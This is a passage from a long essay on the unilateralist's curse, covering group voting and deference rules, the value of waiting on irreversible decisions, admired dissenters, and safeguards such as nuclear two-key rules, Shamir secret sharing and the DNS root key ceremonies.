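Bostrom and colleagues' voting norm gives a vote only to those able to take the step. That group is often easy to identify, but it may consist mainly of supporters, because nations that opposed the aerosols may never have built the planes. If only supporters built planes and the programme's true value is −1, about three of the twenty nations would have a vote. They would approve the programme unanimously unless some had changed their minds, whereas a vote among all twenty would reject it by about seventeen to three.

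People affected by an initiative may also have a moral claim to vote on it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors, two of whom favour an initiative that nearly all of the millions it affects oppose. They also raise the possibility of giving a vote to anyone competent to judge, but do not settle who should vote. The choice can change the result. Most officials with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg leaked, would presumably have voted against releasing them, while the American public might have voted in favour. Some groups should not hold together. In the draft, Bostrom and colleagues describe a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. Society is better off if each leaves whenever he thinks it best, without deferring to the others.

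Weitzman imagines a world assembly in which every country votes on geoengineering, perhaps in proportion to its population, with an executive to penalise countries that ignored its decisions and a court to settle disputes. Increasing the amount of cooling would require three-quarters of the votes, while reducing it would require only one-quarter. If votes were weighted by population, China and India, with about 35 per cent of the world's people, could together block any increase and force any cut. They would have this power whatever they knew about the climate, so the fairest electorate is not necessarily the best informed.

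Nations that vote on whether to act must also decide whether to admit one that will ignore the result. Bostrom and colleagues describe five nations, four of which agree to abide by a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote but will go ahead regardless. Including it seems unfair, because it would influence the others without giving up any of its own freedom, and excluding it might encourage others to accept the rules. But an excluded nation could still release its aerosols, and the other four would lose whatever its scientists know.

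### Voting against one's own evidence

Like jurors who must be unanimous, members of other groups may do better to vote against their own evidence, even if they all want the same thing. Suppose good and bad steps are equally common and equally important, each of five members knows only whether their own evidence is for or against, and a step needs four approvals. A member with unfavourable evidence affects the outcome only if exactly three of the other four approve. Three members then have favourable evidence and two have unfavourable evidence, so the step is 84 per cent likely to be good and the member should vote yes. If several members reason this way, a step can pass even when fewer than four have favourable evidence.

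A three-vote rule removes this problem. A member's vote then matters only when the other four are evenly divided, so members should vote on their own evidence. More generally, when well-meaning members agree about the stakes, the quorum that works best with honest votes also gives nobody a reason to vote dishonestly, because both depend on what a member should conclude when their vote is decisive. A quorum set too high can therefore produce less caution than intended.

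Sah and Stiglitz concluded that a member who is usually right never gains by voting against the evidence, whatever the quorum. But they compared honest voting only with always voting against one's evidence. They did not consider members who vote the same way whatever their evidence, such as a juror who always votes guilty.

Members who want different things may also lie about their preferences, which Weitzman's rule discourages. In the earlier example, twenty nations wanted between zero and 1.9 degrees of cooling, and the three-quarters rule stopped at half a degree. A nation that wants 1 degree gains nothing by claiming to want 1.9, because it already counts among the nations that want more than half a degree. A nation that wants 0.3 could change the result only by claiming to want more than half a degree, which would push the level further from what it wants. Weitzman notes that even groups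 of voters cannot profit from lying under rules of this kind, as long as each voter has one preferred level and likes others less the further they are from it.

Pooled estimates have no such protection. If four nations honestly put the aerosols' value at −1 and a fifth falsely claims +10, the average is +1.2 and the programme goes ahead. A majority vote would reject it four to one. Averaging gives the best results in the table when everyone is honest, but a single liar can control the outcome.

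### Deferring to people one cannot consult

Actors who don't know of each other can't hold a vote, but each can consult people it does know. Suppose twenty scientists have separately discovered the same dangerous method, whose publication is worth −1. Each asks two trusted colleagues and publishes only if all three agree. Any one trio approves about 0.4 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of the twenty trios approves is 7.7 per cent, compared with 96.8 per cent if each scientist decides alone. If publication were worth +1, a single trio would block it 40 per cent of the time, but the chance that all twenty would do so is negligible. Strict local rules therefore rarely prevent a good publication when many groups are considering the same step. The calculation assumes that all sixty people's errors are independent, which is optimistic for scientists who read the same journals.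 A scientist who is the only discoverer would also lose many good publications by following this rule.

Consultation can also increase the risk, because everyone who hears the method becomes able to publish it. If a lone discoverer of a method worth −1 decides by herself, she will publish it 15.9 per cent of the time. If she tells four colleagues and all five respect a majority vote, the risk falls to 3.1 per cent. If all five instead follow their own judgement, it rises to 57.8 per cent. If those are the only two possibilities, consulting them lowers the risk only when she is at least 77 per cent sure that everyone will respect the vote. In choosing whom to tell, she should therefore give more weight to whether colleagues will respect the vote than to their expertise.

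The draft suggests an alternative that discloses nothing. Experts who have found a way to make HIV spread through the air could imagine that outsiders knew the method, and ask whether a majority of them would want it released in the actual world, where few people know it. The question has to be about the actual world, because outsiders who imagined that everyone already had the method might see no harm in publishing it. But the experts have to guess how the outsiders would answer, so any mistake the experts share will affect the imagined vote too.

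### Actors who do not comply

A procedure removes the curse only among those who follow it. If four of five nations defer to a vote among themselves that requires three approvals, they will approve the −1 programme only 1.4 per cent of the time. But if the fifth nation acts on its own estimate, the chance of a release is 17 per cent. The risk depends mainly on the number of holdouts. It is at least 15.9 per cent with one holdout, 40.4 per cent with three and 57.8 per cent with five, however many others comply and however well they vote.

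The principle of conformity also applies only to people who act for the common good. A company that expects to profit from a release has no reason to follow it, and neither does a government whose values differ from the majority's, unless it expects others to defer to it in return. Someone who believes that the vote was corrupt, or that the wrong people took part, may see no reason to accept the result either. The choice of electorate therefore matters practically as well as morally, because more people will refuse to accept a vote they think is unfair.

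National laws bind people who would not defer voluntarily, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that deference to national law creates a new unilateralist situation among nations. The country with the most favourable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. Suppose a hundred laboratories, five in each of twenty countries, could take a step worth −1, and the laboratories in each country follow a national majority vote. Each vote wrongly approves the step only 3.1 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one country approves it is still about 47 per cent. That is much lower than if each laboratory decided alone, when at least one would almost certainly take the step. However, a laboratory that is outvoted at home may be able to move to a country that approved.

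A majority vote of all hundred laboratories would almost never approve the step. But Weitzman admits that his proposal for an assembly is almost surely naive, since there are very few precedents for international votes that bind the losing countries.

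## When acting alone is right and waiting is costly

Even a fair vote that everyone obeyed would sometimes stop the one person who was right. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection to their principle of conformity. They concede that, judged against history, following the principle might have left the world worse off, since mavericks and dissidents started much of what people now regard as progress. In a draft of the paper, they wrote that on one reading of the principle, Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the earth goes round the sun. They called this implication "embarrassing for our argumentation". They left Galileo out of the published paper but kept the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers.

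### The dissenters people admire

*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good*, a 2020 post by David Hornbein on the forum LessWrong, adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, Stanislav Petrov, Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. All four acted without the approval of most people around them, but their situations had little else in common.

In 1847 Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor in Vienna, made the staff of a maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths among mothers fell from about 11 per cent in 1846 to just over 1 per cent in 1848, yet many leading doctors rejected his explanation for years. His experiment was cheap and affected one clinic, and the staff could have stopped washing at any time. The curse does little harm in such cases, because a mistaken trial ends when somebody notices it isn't working.

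Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre in September 1983 when the system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, and he was right. He had only minutes to decide and nobody better informed to ask. But he was preventing an irreversible step, and if he had been wrong, ground radar would soon have shown it. His case therefore supports letting one person stop a launch but not order one.

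Tubman escaped from slavery in Maryland and went back to guide about seventy others to freedom. Schindler protected about 1,200 Jews from the Nazis. The people who would have outvoted them gave the victims' interests little or no weight, so the disagreement was not about how to serve the common good. The principle of conformity covers only disagreements among people who want what is best for everyone, so it did not require Tubman to defer to slaveholders.

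A commenter on *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* makes a similar point about Ellsberg. Many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in the conduct that the papers revealed, so their silence is weak evidence about whether disclosure would help the country. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that including the public in the imagined vote might also justify the leak, but this gives a would-be leaker a lot of freedom to pick voters who agree with him. Ellsberg's conduct is better evidence of care than any imagined vote, since he first asked members of Congress to make the papers public and he held back the volumes on peace negotiations.

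Galileo is a harder case. In a note to the draft, Bostrom and colleagues question whether he was in a unilateralist situation at all, since it is unclear that many others could have done what he did or that everyone involved cared only about the common good. The first doubt is weak, because Copernicus's book had been in print for decades and other astronomers were defending the theory. The principle lets people keep their own opinions, but that doesn't help Galileo much if he may not publish his. A better answer is that a minority persuades a majority by publishing its arguments. If a group silenced its dissenters, it would go on deferring to a majority that had no way to learn it was wrong. Arguing for a step is therefore usually harmless, even when taking it alone would not be. It can be harmful in cases like the airborne HIV variant, where explaining the idea gives people the means to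 carry it out.

### What the historical record can prove

The dissenters' record may look good partly because people remember the lone actors who succeeded, and nobody has counted those who failed. This is more likely if, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest, successes were rarer than failures but more spectacular.

Even a complete and favourable record of lone initiatives would be weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose each initiative brings a benefit of 1 but also has a one in 10,000 chance of a loss of 100,000. Its expected value is then about −9. Yet a thousand such initiatives would have about a 90 per cent chance of passing without a disaster, leaving a record of a thousand successes. The worst outcomes are also missing from any history, because nobody would survive to record them.

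One commenter on *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* argued that lone action is good "until it suddenly isn't". The commenter's point was that if the inventor of the machine gun had held back, somebody else would have invented it a little later, but some future inventions could end civilisation. Another commenter replied that every age has been able to call itself different, and that people have always feared new things, from bronze to new trade routes. That is a fair warning against panic, but the question is whether a single person can now cause worldwide and permanent harm, which few older inventions allowed. Someone suggested the printing press as one that did, and the answer was that a text does nothing until many readers choose to act on it.

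In the draft, Bostrom and colleagues offer two further explanations for why the principle might be sound even if following it would have made history worse. One is luck, since a gambler may be irrationally sure of a dice roll and still win. Luck seems unlikely to last for centuries, but if the outcomes were linked, many separate acts of defiance may have amounted to one large bet on the benefits of science, which happened to succeed. This is possible, but almost any rule could be defended in the same way against almost any evidence.

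The other explanation is that people in the past deferred far too much for unrelated reasons, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. If so, whether to adopt the principle today depends on how much of that excessive deference remains.

### Pressures that already discourage lone action

*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* argues that plenty already discourages people from acting alone. In experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch in the 1950s, many people gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines because everyone else in the room had done so. People are also loyal to friends and factions. Dissenters have faced execution, prison and lawsuits, or more often the loss of funding and promotion. It is also hard to find a better way of doing things. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* suggests that people may already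 conform to about the right degree without thinking about it, in which case a deliberate rule to conform would make them conform too much.

The four-actor model shows how such a rule could block good initiatives. The best policy for four well-meaning actors is to act only on an estimate above 1. Suppose fear of disapproval already leads them to use that threshold, and they then learn about the curse and raise it to 2. A harmful initiative worth −1 now goes ahead 0.5 per cent of the time instead of 8.8 per cent, but a good one worth +1 goes ahead only half the time, down from 94 per cent. In the draft, Bostrom and colleagues compare correcting only one of two opposite biases to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other.

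The pressure to conform is probably stronger in some fields than in others. Bostrom and colleagues think it has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for being original and for being first. In experiments by Lewis and colleagues, participants acted alone too often, which also suggests that ordinary caution is not enough. But those participants faced no angry employer or hostile public, so the experiments cannot show how a whistleblower would behave.

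*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* concludes that people who oppose an action should argue from the specific harm it would do. It adds that in dangerous fields such as weapons technology, the harms are widely understood and well-meaning lone actors are a minor part of the problem. The horsepox synthesis is a counterexample, since the researchers apparently meant well and specialists in their field understood the danger. Arguments about specific harms also come too late when the actor tells nobody in advance.

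### How much a majority's disagreement proves

A lone dissenter should give way to a majority only so far as the majority has evidence that the dissenter lacks. In the example of the 15 scientists, one had a favourable signal and learned that the other 14 had unfavourable ones. If each signal is independent and 75 per cent reliable, the paper is almost certainly bad. But if all 14 were repeating a single review that is 75 per cent reliable, their disagreement would count as one signal, which would cancel hers and leave a 50 per cent chance that the paper is good. If her own evidence were 90 per cent reliable in that case, she could be 75 per cent sure that the paper was good.

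A commenter on *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* connects this with the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. When forecasters who usually disagree reach the same conclusion, Tetlock recommends being more confident in it than any one of them is. A group can benefit from this only if its members have formed their own views, which pressure to conform discourages. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to the slogan of Bostrom and colleagues but puts more emphasis on the duty to think independently.

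Dissenters can also misuse the point about shared sources by assuming too readily that their critics are all copying each other. An actor who wants to discount a majority should be able to name the common source and say what is wrong with it. He Jiankui could not have done this, because the scientists who opposed editing embryos had separate grounds for concern, including accidental changes to other genes and the lack of any medical need.

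### When institutions already manage the curse

Armstrong observes that a society can work well even if its members judge badly. Courts, elections, markets and academic debate set people against one another, so one side's bias helps to check the other's. An inventor with too much faith in an idea still has to persuade investors, regulators and customers. In such fields, individuals who tried to correct for the curse would duplicate these checks, and society would lose the ideas they dropped.

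He makes exceptions for rare but extreme disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. Societies prepare badly for rare disasters because memories of the last one fade. If a company knows that its regulator is corrupt or has come to serve the industry, the company must take over the responsibility. In 2016, he thought that future AI, unlike the systems of the time, would fall under all three exceptions.

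Armstrong's view fits the cases well. Semmelweis and the founder of a risky company can safely act on their own judgement, while the designer of leaded petrol could not. The view is less useful to someone deciding whether a check exists, because a person who is optimistic about a project may also be optimistic about the checks on it. Many people looked at the horsepox project before publication, but none of them clearly had the job of stopping it. Before relying on an institution, an actor should find out who in it could refuse and whether a refusal would be binding.

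### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have a separate argument for caution that applies even to a single, unbiased decision-maker. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, developed it independently. Henry's example was a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners usually replaced each uncertain benefit with its average and compared the totals. Henry proved that this method leads to too many irreversible decisions, even if the planners are not risk-averse.

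A forest left standing this year can still be cleared for a road next year, when people may know more about what the forest is worth, but a felled forest cannot be restored. *Quasi-option value* is the value of the information a decision-maker gains by putting off an irreversible choice. Comparing average outcomes leaves this value out.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) gives a two-period example. A project costs 1 and is equally likely to bring benefits of 4 or nothing, so it either gains 3 or loses 1. Starting now is worth 1 on average, so a conventional analysis would recommend it. But if the decision-maker will learn by next year which case is true, it can wait and go ahead only in the good case. Waiting is then worth 1.5 on average, because it gains 3 half the time and loses nothing otherwise. Waiting is better unless a year's delay destroys more than a third of the project's value.

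More generally, let p be the chance that a step is good, G the gain if it is, H the harm if it is bad, and β the share of the gain that survives the delay. If the truth will be known by next year, waiting is better when

(1 − p)H > (1 − β)pG

The left side is the expected harm that waiting avoids, and the right side is the expected benefit that waiting loses. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) states the same rule for companies: they should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

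Wrongly going ahead can be much worse than wrongly waiting, because it causes the permanent loss H, whereas waiting only delays the step by a period. This asymmetry disappears if the step is reversible, because H is then small, or if the decision-maker learns nothing by waiting. In Traeger's example, a decision-maker that learned nothing would face the same gamble a year later, now worth slightly less. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that postponing has value only if one learns something in the meantime, and that the information has value only if one can still choose.

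The result does not change if other actors might take the step anyway, because a well-meaning actor's choice matters only when nobody else acts, and in that case the comparison above applies. The expectation that someone else will eventually take the step is therefore a poor reason to act now, unless the actor would do it more safely.

The value of waiting can be modest. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified conserving more of them, but it mattered considerably less than the weight given to benefits for the rest of the world. The chapter reports finding few other estimates of the value of waiting in environmental decisions.

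### When delay is irreversible too

A mistaken delay is easy to correct only if what it puts at risk survives. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and a later decision to release mosquitoes that cannot carry it would not help those who had already died. One way to spread such a change is a *gene drive*, which makes nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit an altered gene, instead of the usual half. Bostrom and colleagues list gene drives among the techniques that a single actor could release, affecting everyone.

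Suppose a modified mosquito has a 95 per cent chance of being safe, in which case it will save 300,000 lives a year for decades. If it is unsafe, it will save nobody and do damage as bad as 10 million deaths. Delaying release for a year to run a trial would lose an expected 285,000 lives. A trial that was certain to detect the danger would avoid an expected loss equal to 500,000 deaths, so it would be better than immediate release. A trial with only an even chance of detecting the danger would avoid an expected loss equal to 250,000 deaths, so immediate release would be better. People who agree on every other number can therefore disagree about whether to wait if they expect to learn different amounts from the trial.

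The curse still applies when a decision is urgent. Each laboratory can misjudge the harm from delay as easily as the danger, and the one that most overestimates the urgency is likely to act first. Serious harm from delay is a reason to decide together quickly, such as by voting within weeks. It justifies acting alone only when there is no time for any vote, as in Petrov's case.

Both acting on climate change and waiting can cause irreversible losses. The OECD notes that governments that postpone action may avoid spending money they can never recover, but warming continues while they wait, and some of it may be permanent too. A government considering an aerosol programme faces the same difficulty, because the sulphur soon falls out of the air but ice sheets that melt during a long debate will not soon return. Waiting is also less useful if governments or researchers forbid the research that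 would inform their decisions. The Harvard project that cancelled its balloon flight in 2021 had hoped to measure how a small plume of particles behaved, so the restraint that stopped the flight also prevented some of the learning that makes waiting worthwhile.

A temporary pause can also become permanent. If resuming a good programme requires the consent of all twenty nations, and each is 95 per cent likely to agree, the chance that all will agree is only 36 per cent. If each nation made a fresh judgement every year, the programme would restart within about three years on average. But a government that refuses out of firm conviction will probably refuse again, and the blocking version of the curse then lasts as long as that government. The American ban on reviewing trials of edited embryos began in 2015 as a clause in an annual spending law, and Congress has kept renewing it.

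An expiry date reduces this risk, since a ban's supporters must then persuade the group to renew it. Berg and his colleagues proposed their moratorium on recombinant DNA along with a meeting to reconsider it, and that meeting ended the moratorium. But a fixed date also lets an impatient actor wait out the ban even if nobody has learned anything. It therefore suits questions that research can answer within a few years better than questions of value.

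### The long reflection as stagnation

The long reflection would be by far the longest of these delays. Ord estimates that waiting ten thousand years would put about two millionths of the reachable galaxies out of reach, so the reflection would be worthwhile if it improved the final choice by slightly more than that. This assumes that humanity is safe while it waits. If each year of waiting carried a one in a million chance of extinction that settling other stars would have removed, the expected loss over ten thousand years would be about 1 per cent, roughly 5,000 times the loss from the galaxies put out of reach.

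One critic argues that a long pause would also damage humanity's ability to think. Groups that misunderstood the world have failed at hunting, war and trade, and people learn from engineering to follow an argument and accept unwelcome results. Without such tests, ideas would spread because they were enjoyable, signalled virtue or shamed unbelievers. The critic believes Japan produced no great advance during the more than two centuries it was closed to most of the world. And if the economy stopped growing, people could gain only at one another's expense, so they would use moral arguments to fight over resources. The critic wants humanity to reflect while it grows and settles the galaxy, not beforehand.

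MacAskill hopes that people would show which societies are better by moving to them. The critic replies that this test fails if the rules also cap each country's population, because the most attractive countries would have to close their borders. A society might also look attractive only because it lived off others. Another reader of the criticism adds that people form many of their values in response to emergencies, so a generation with no urgent causes might care about different things, for better or worse.

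These objections are strongest against a reflection that stops economic growth, which neither MacAskill nor Ord clearly asks for. But a ban on settling other stars would eventually limit growth. At 1 per cent a year, output would grow about twentyfold in three centuries, which seems possible within the solar system. In ten thousand years it would grow by a factor of about 10^43, which does not seem possible there. Ord's shorter reflection could therefore avoid stagnation, but MacAskill's longer one probably could not.

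The evidence that competition improves thinking is weaker. Competition rewards accurate beliefs about weapons and prices, but it has also rewarded conquest and propaganda, and the critic gives no example of it correcting a moral error. Reflecting while settling the galaxy would also defeat the purpose of reflecting, because the settlers' values might spread irreversibly before anyone had finished examining them.

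### When to defer

The table applies the main tests to the admired dissenters and to some actors who should have held back, along with the hypothetical mosquito.

| Case | Could anyone reverse it? | What would waiting cost? | Did the objectors want the common good? | Defer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semmelweis's handwashing | Yes, at once | Mothers' lives | Mostly | No |
| Petrov's report | Yes, within minutes | The chance to prevent a launch | He had no time to ask | No |
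| Tubman's rescues | Only by recapture | Years in slavery | No | No |
| Ellsberg's leak | No | Perhaps a longer war | Only some | Disputed |
| Austin's rabbits | No | Some hunting | He asked nobody | Yes |
| Horsepox | No | Perhaps a later vaccine | Yes | Yes |
| Modified mosquito | Probably not | Many lives | Mostly | Depends on what a trial could show |

An actor should defer when the step is irreversible, the possible harm is large, other capable and well-meaning people have separately considered it and declined, and someone will learn something by waiting. The case for deferring is weaker if the step is easy to undo, if the objectors all rely on one doubtful source, or if the objectors gain from stopping it. It is weaker still if delay destroys what the step would have saved. Existing checks support going ahead only if they can stop a bad step later.

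These tests often conflict, and the actor who applies them may be biased. Somebody who wants to release a mosquito can easily persuade himself that he would learn nothing from the trial and that the objectors all relied on the same report. He can guard against this by writing down beforehand what evidence would change his mind, and asking someone who opposes the release to judge whether that evidence has appeared.

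## Shared keys and the removal of capacity

An actor who has promised to defer can change his mind at the last moment, even if he wrote down beforehand what ought to stop him. A lock that needs two keys, held by different people, enforces a quorum rule whatever he decides, because he can't open it alone. Destroying the means of acting goes further, because then no group can act either.

### Two officers and a code

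An article in War on the Rocks, an online journal on security, distinguishes the legal authority to order a nuclear strike from the physical ability to carry one out. The *two-person rule* limits this physical ability. American land-based missiles launch only if two officers each turn a key, and nobody may approach a nuclear weapon alone, as the computer scientist Ross Anderson explains in *Nuclear Command and Control*.

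A similar rule may have prevented a nuclear war. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to surface. Its captain thought war had started and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. According to Anderson, all three senior officers had to agree to fire, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

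Two people on the spot can still agree to act without orders. Some American weapons were also in the hands of allies. Around 1960, American inspectors found aircraft in Germany and Turkey ready for take-off with nuclear bombs aboard and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The inspectors asked the sentry in Germany what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the inspection, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

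In 1962 President Kennedy ordered technical locks for the nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces, about 7,000 in all. These locks, called *permissive action links*, stop a weapon from arming until someone enters a code, which commanders release only when the President authorises the weapon's use. Engineers put the lock deep inside the weapon so that a thief cannot wire around it. In later models, too many wrong codes disable the weapon until the factory rebuilds it. The designers wanted to stop even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory from setting off the weapon without the code.

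These controls prevent anyone below the President from using American weapons alone, but the President can order a strike without anyone else's agreement.

### The British exception

Warheads on British submarines, by contrast, have no permissive action links. Only the prime minister may order a nuclear strike in the United Kingdom (The Japan Times, 2025), but UK Defence Journal reports that a commander with the support of his crew can launch without receiving any code.

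According to Anderson, Britain did not adopt the American system for its submarines because the government worried that an attack that killed the President and his successors would leave a commander with weapons he could not arm. British officers instead keep the arming material in safes on board, with a handwritten letter from the prime minister. Forces News reports that the letter is thought to give one of four instructions: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under American or Australian command.

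Security on British aircraft bombs was looser still. Schneier (2007) reports in *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod* that until 1998 a person could arm one by turning a bicycle-lock key, with no code and no second key. Security depended almost entirely on guards and procedures.

Nobody can sail a submarine and fire its missiles alone, so the crew forms a kind of quorum. But its members depend on the same radio signals and the same commander, so if they wrongly came to believe that an attack had destroyed London, they would probably all believe it at once.

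### Splitting a secret

Someone who knows an entire code can act alone. Cryptographers solved this with *secret sharing*, which divides a secret among n people so that any k of them can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. George Blakley and Adi Shamir each invented a method in 1979.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

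His own method uses a curve. Suppose that the code is 7, and any two of three officers should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x

The arithmetic is *modulo 11*, so only the remainder after dividing by 11 counts, much as 15 hours after midnight is 3 o'clock. The secret is the line's height at x = 0. Officer 1 receives f(1) = 10. Officer 2 receives f(2) = 13, which becomes 2. Officer 3 receives f(3) = 16, which becomes 5.

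Two points fix a line, so any two officers can work back to its height at 0:

- Officers 1 and 2 find a slope of 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Going back one step from officer 1's share gives 10 − 3 = 7.
- Officers 2 and 3 find a slope of 5 − 2 = 3. Going back two steps from officer 2's share gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11.
- Officers 1 and 3 find a change of 5 − 10 = −5, or 6, over two steps, so the slope is 3. Going back one step again gives 7.

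From a single share, Officer 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 4, the slope would be 6, and if it were 0, the slope would be 10. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and since the dealer chose the slope at random, the share makes no secret more likely than another. In ordinary arithmetic, however, a share of 10 and a positive slope would prove that the secret was below 10.

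To require three officers, the dealer uses a parabola, because it takes three points to determine one. To require k officers, the dealer uses a curve of degree k − 1. Real systems use a very large prime instead of 11, because anyone could guess a secret with only eleven possible values. The dealer can also replace old shares by drawing a new curve through the same secret, so a spy who steals one share before the change and another after it gains nothing by combining them.

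The secret is vulnerable when the dealer splits it and when the officers reassemble it, because the whole secret is then in one place. Anyone who copies it at either point can act alone from then on. Shamir suggests having a machine rebuild a company's signing key for each cheque and destroy it straight afterwards. Some newer systems let each holder sign with their own share, without ever assembling the key.

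### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as website addresses into the numbers computers use, and its top level is the *root zone*. Digital signatures let a computer check that an answer is genuine, and the chain of signatures starts from a single root key. A thief who had that key and could intercept traffic could pass off forged addresses as real.

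ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, one on each coast of the United States. The devices never connect to a network and can erase the key if somebody tampers with them. Staff and outside witnesses gather at one of the sites, usually four times a year, to sign the working keys for a three-month period, according to *Key Signing Ceremonies* by IANA, the part of ICANN that looks after the root.

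Seven outside volunteers act as officers for each site, and three must take part before a device will work. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), no officer may be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. A different group of seven holds shares of the key that protects the backups, and five of them must combine their shares to rebuild it. All seven must prove every year that they still have their shares.

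One of the volunteers describes the work in *Signing the root in public* (2025), on the blog of APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. The volunteer's key opens a box inside a safe, which other people open. ICANN staff then follow a written script while the volunteers check seals and serial numbers and the public watches a live video. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* adds that the organisers try to have at least four officers in the room in case one cannot finish.

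IANA sets the same PIN, 11223344, for every officer's card and prints it in its public policy. This adds little risk, because the cards never leave the guarded building and an intruder who reached three of them would already have passed much harder barriers. Separate PINs would mostly add the risk that officers forget them.

The root key can also be replaced. ICANN began signing with a new one on 11 October 2026 and plans to revoke the old one on 11 January 2027. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, reports that the change went to plan, although it affected some systems. A stolen root key would cause serious trouble until ICANN replaced it, but a stolen virus can't be replaced in this way.

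### How many keys to require

The choice of k trades one danger for another. Suppose that seven people hold keys, that each has a 5 per cent chance of being willing to misuse theirs, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when the group has a good reason to act. If all these chances are independent, the results are:

| Keys needed, out of 7 | Enough holders would misuse them | Too few holders available |
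|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | under 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 2.6% |
| 7 | under 0.001% | 52.2% |

The theft and loss of keys are separate risks from the chance that honest voters misjudge a step. Shamir recommends that n, the total number of keys, be 2k − 1, where k is the number needed. With seven keys and four needed, the group can lose any three and still have enough, and a thief who steals any three gets nothing.

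The best k depends on which failure does more harm. A group that guards a dangerous pathogen can tolerate being locked out for months, so it should require many keys. The officers of the root zone can't wait as long, because the signatures expire. A state that relies on nuclear retaliation can hardly wait at all.

Raising k does little against a threat that affects every holder at once. If there were a 1 per cent chance that one government or gang could coerce all seven holders, the risk of misuse would be at least 1 per cent even if all seven keys were required. The volunteer who wrote for APNIC worries about a milder version. Both root key sites are in the United States, so its government could keep the foreign volunteers out, however many countries they came from.

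People can also defeat the separation of keys for convenience or in an emergency. During the pandemic in 2020, officers could not travel, so some of them sent their keys to ICANN's staff, who opened the boxes while the officers watched by video. That was probably the right decision, since the alternative would have put the root zone's signatures at risk, but for a while ICANN held keys that were meant to be a check on it.

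Routine also weakens a quorum, but less visibly. In 2007 the crew of an American bomber unknowingly flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed they were missing for 36 hours. Anderson lists five checks that should have caught the mistake. Handlers worked from an out-of-date schedule, the ground crew did not look through the portholes that would have shown the warheads were live, the crew who moved the missiles did not wait for the inspection to finish, the control centre did not check the numbers that the driver called in, and the navigator inspected only the wing without live missiles.

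If each of five checkers misses an error one time in ten, and they work independently, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases. But people take less care when they expect others to catch their mistakes. If that expectation made each checker miss more than about 63 per cent of errors, the five together would miss more errors than one careful person working alone.

Nuclear weapons pose the hardest version of the trade-off, because their owners want them always to work when authorised and never otherwise. American commanders resisted permissive action links for years because a lock that stops a rogue officer might also stop a loyal one in wartime. Anderson cites the former launch officer Bruce Blair's claim that the air force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, though others say the code was only one of several controls. Another article in War on the Rocks argues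 that no system can combine the flexibility war requires with tight control over launches.

Secret sharing eases the conflict but doesn't remove it. In a crisis, a government could activate a backup system that lets any two of many commanders arm a weapon, so that an enemy could not disable the arsenal by killing a few leaders. Ten commanders form 45 possible pairs and fifty form 1,225, and the chance that some pair would act wrongly grows with the number of pairs.

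### Destroying the last smallpox

If nobody has the means to take a step, there are no keyholders to corrupt. The best-known attempt to remove the means involved the smallpox virus. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, the virus escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer. Most countries then destroyed their samples or handed them over. Since the 1980s the virus has officially been kept in only two places, which are now the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta and the Vector laboratory in Siberia.

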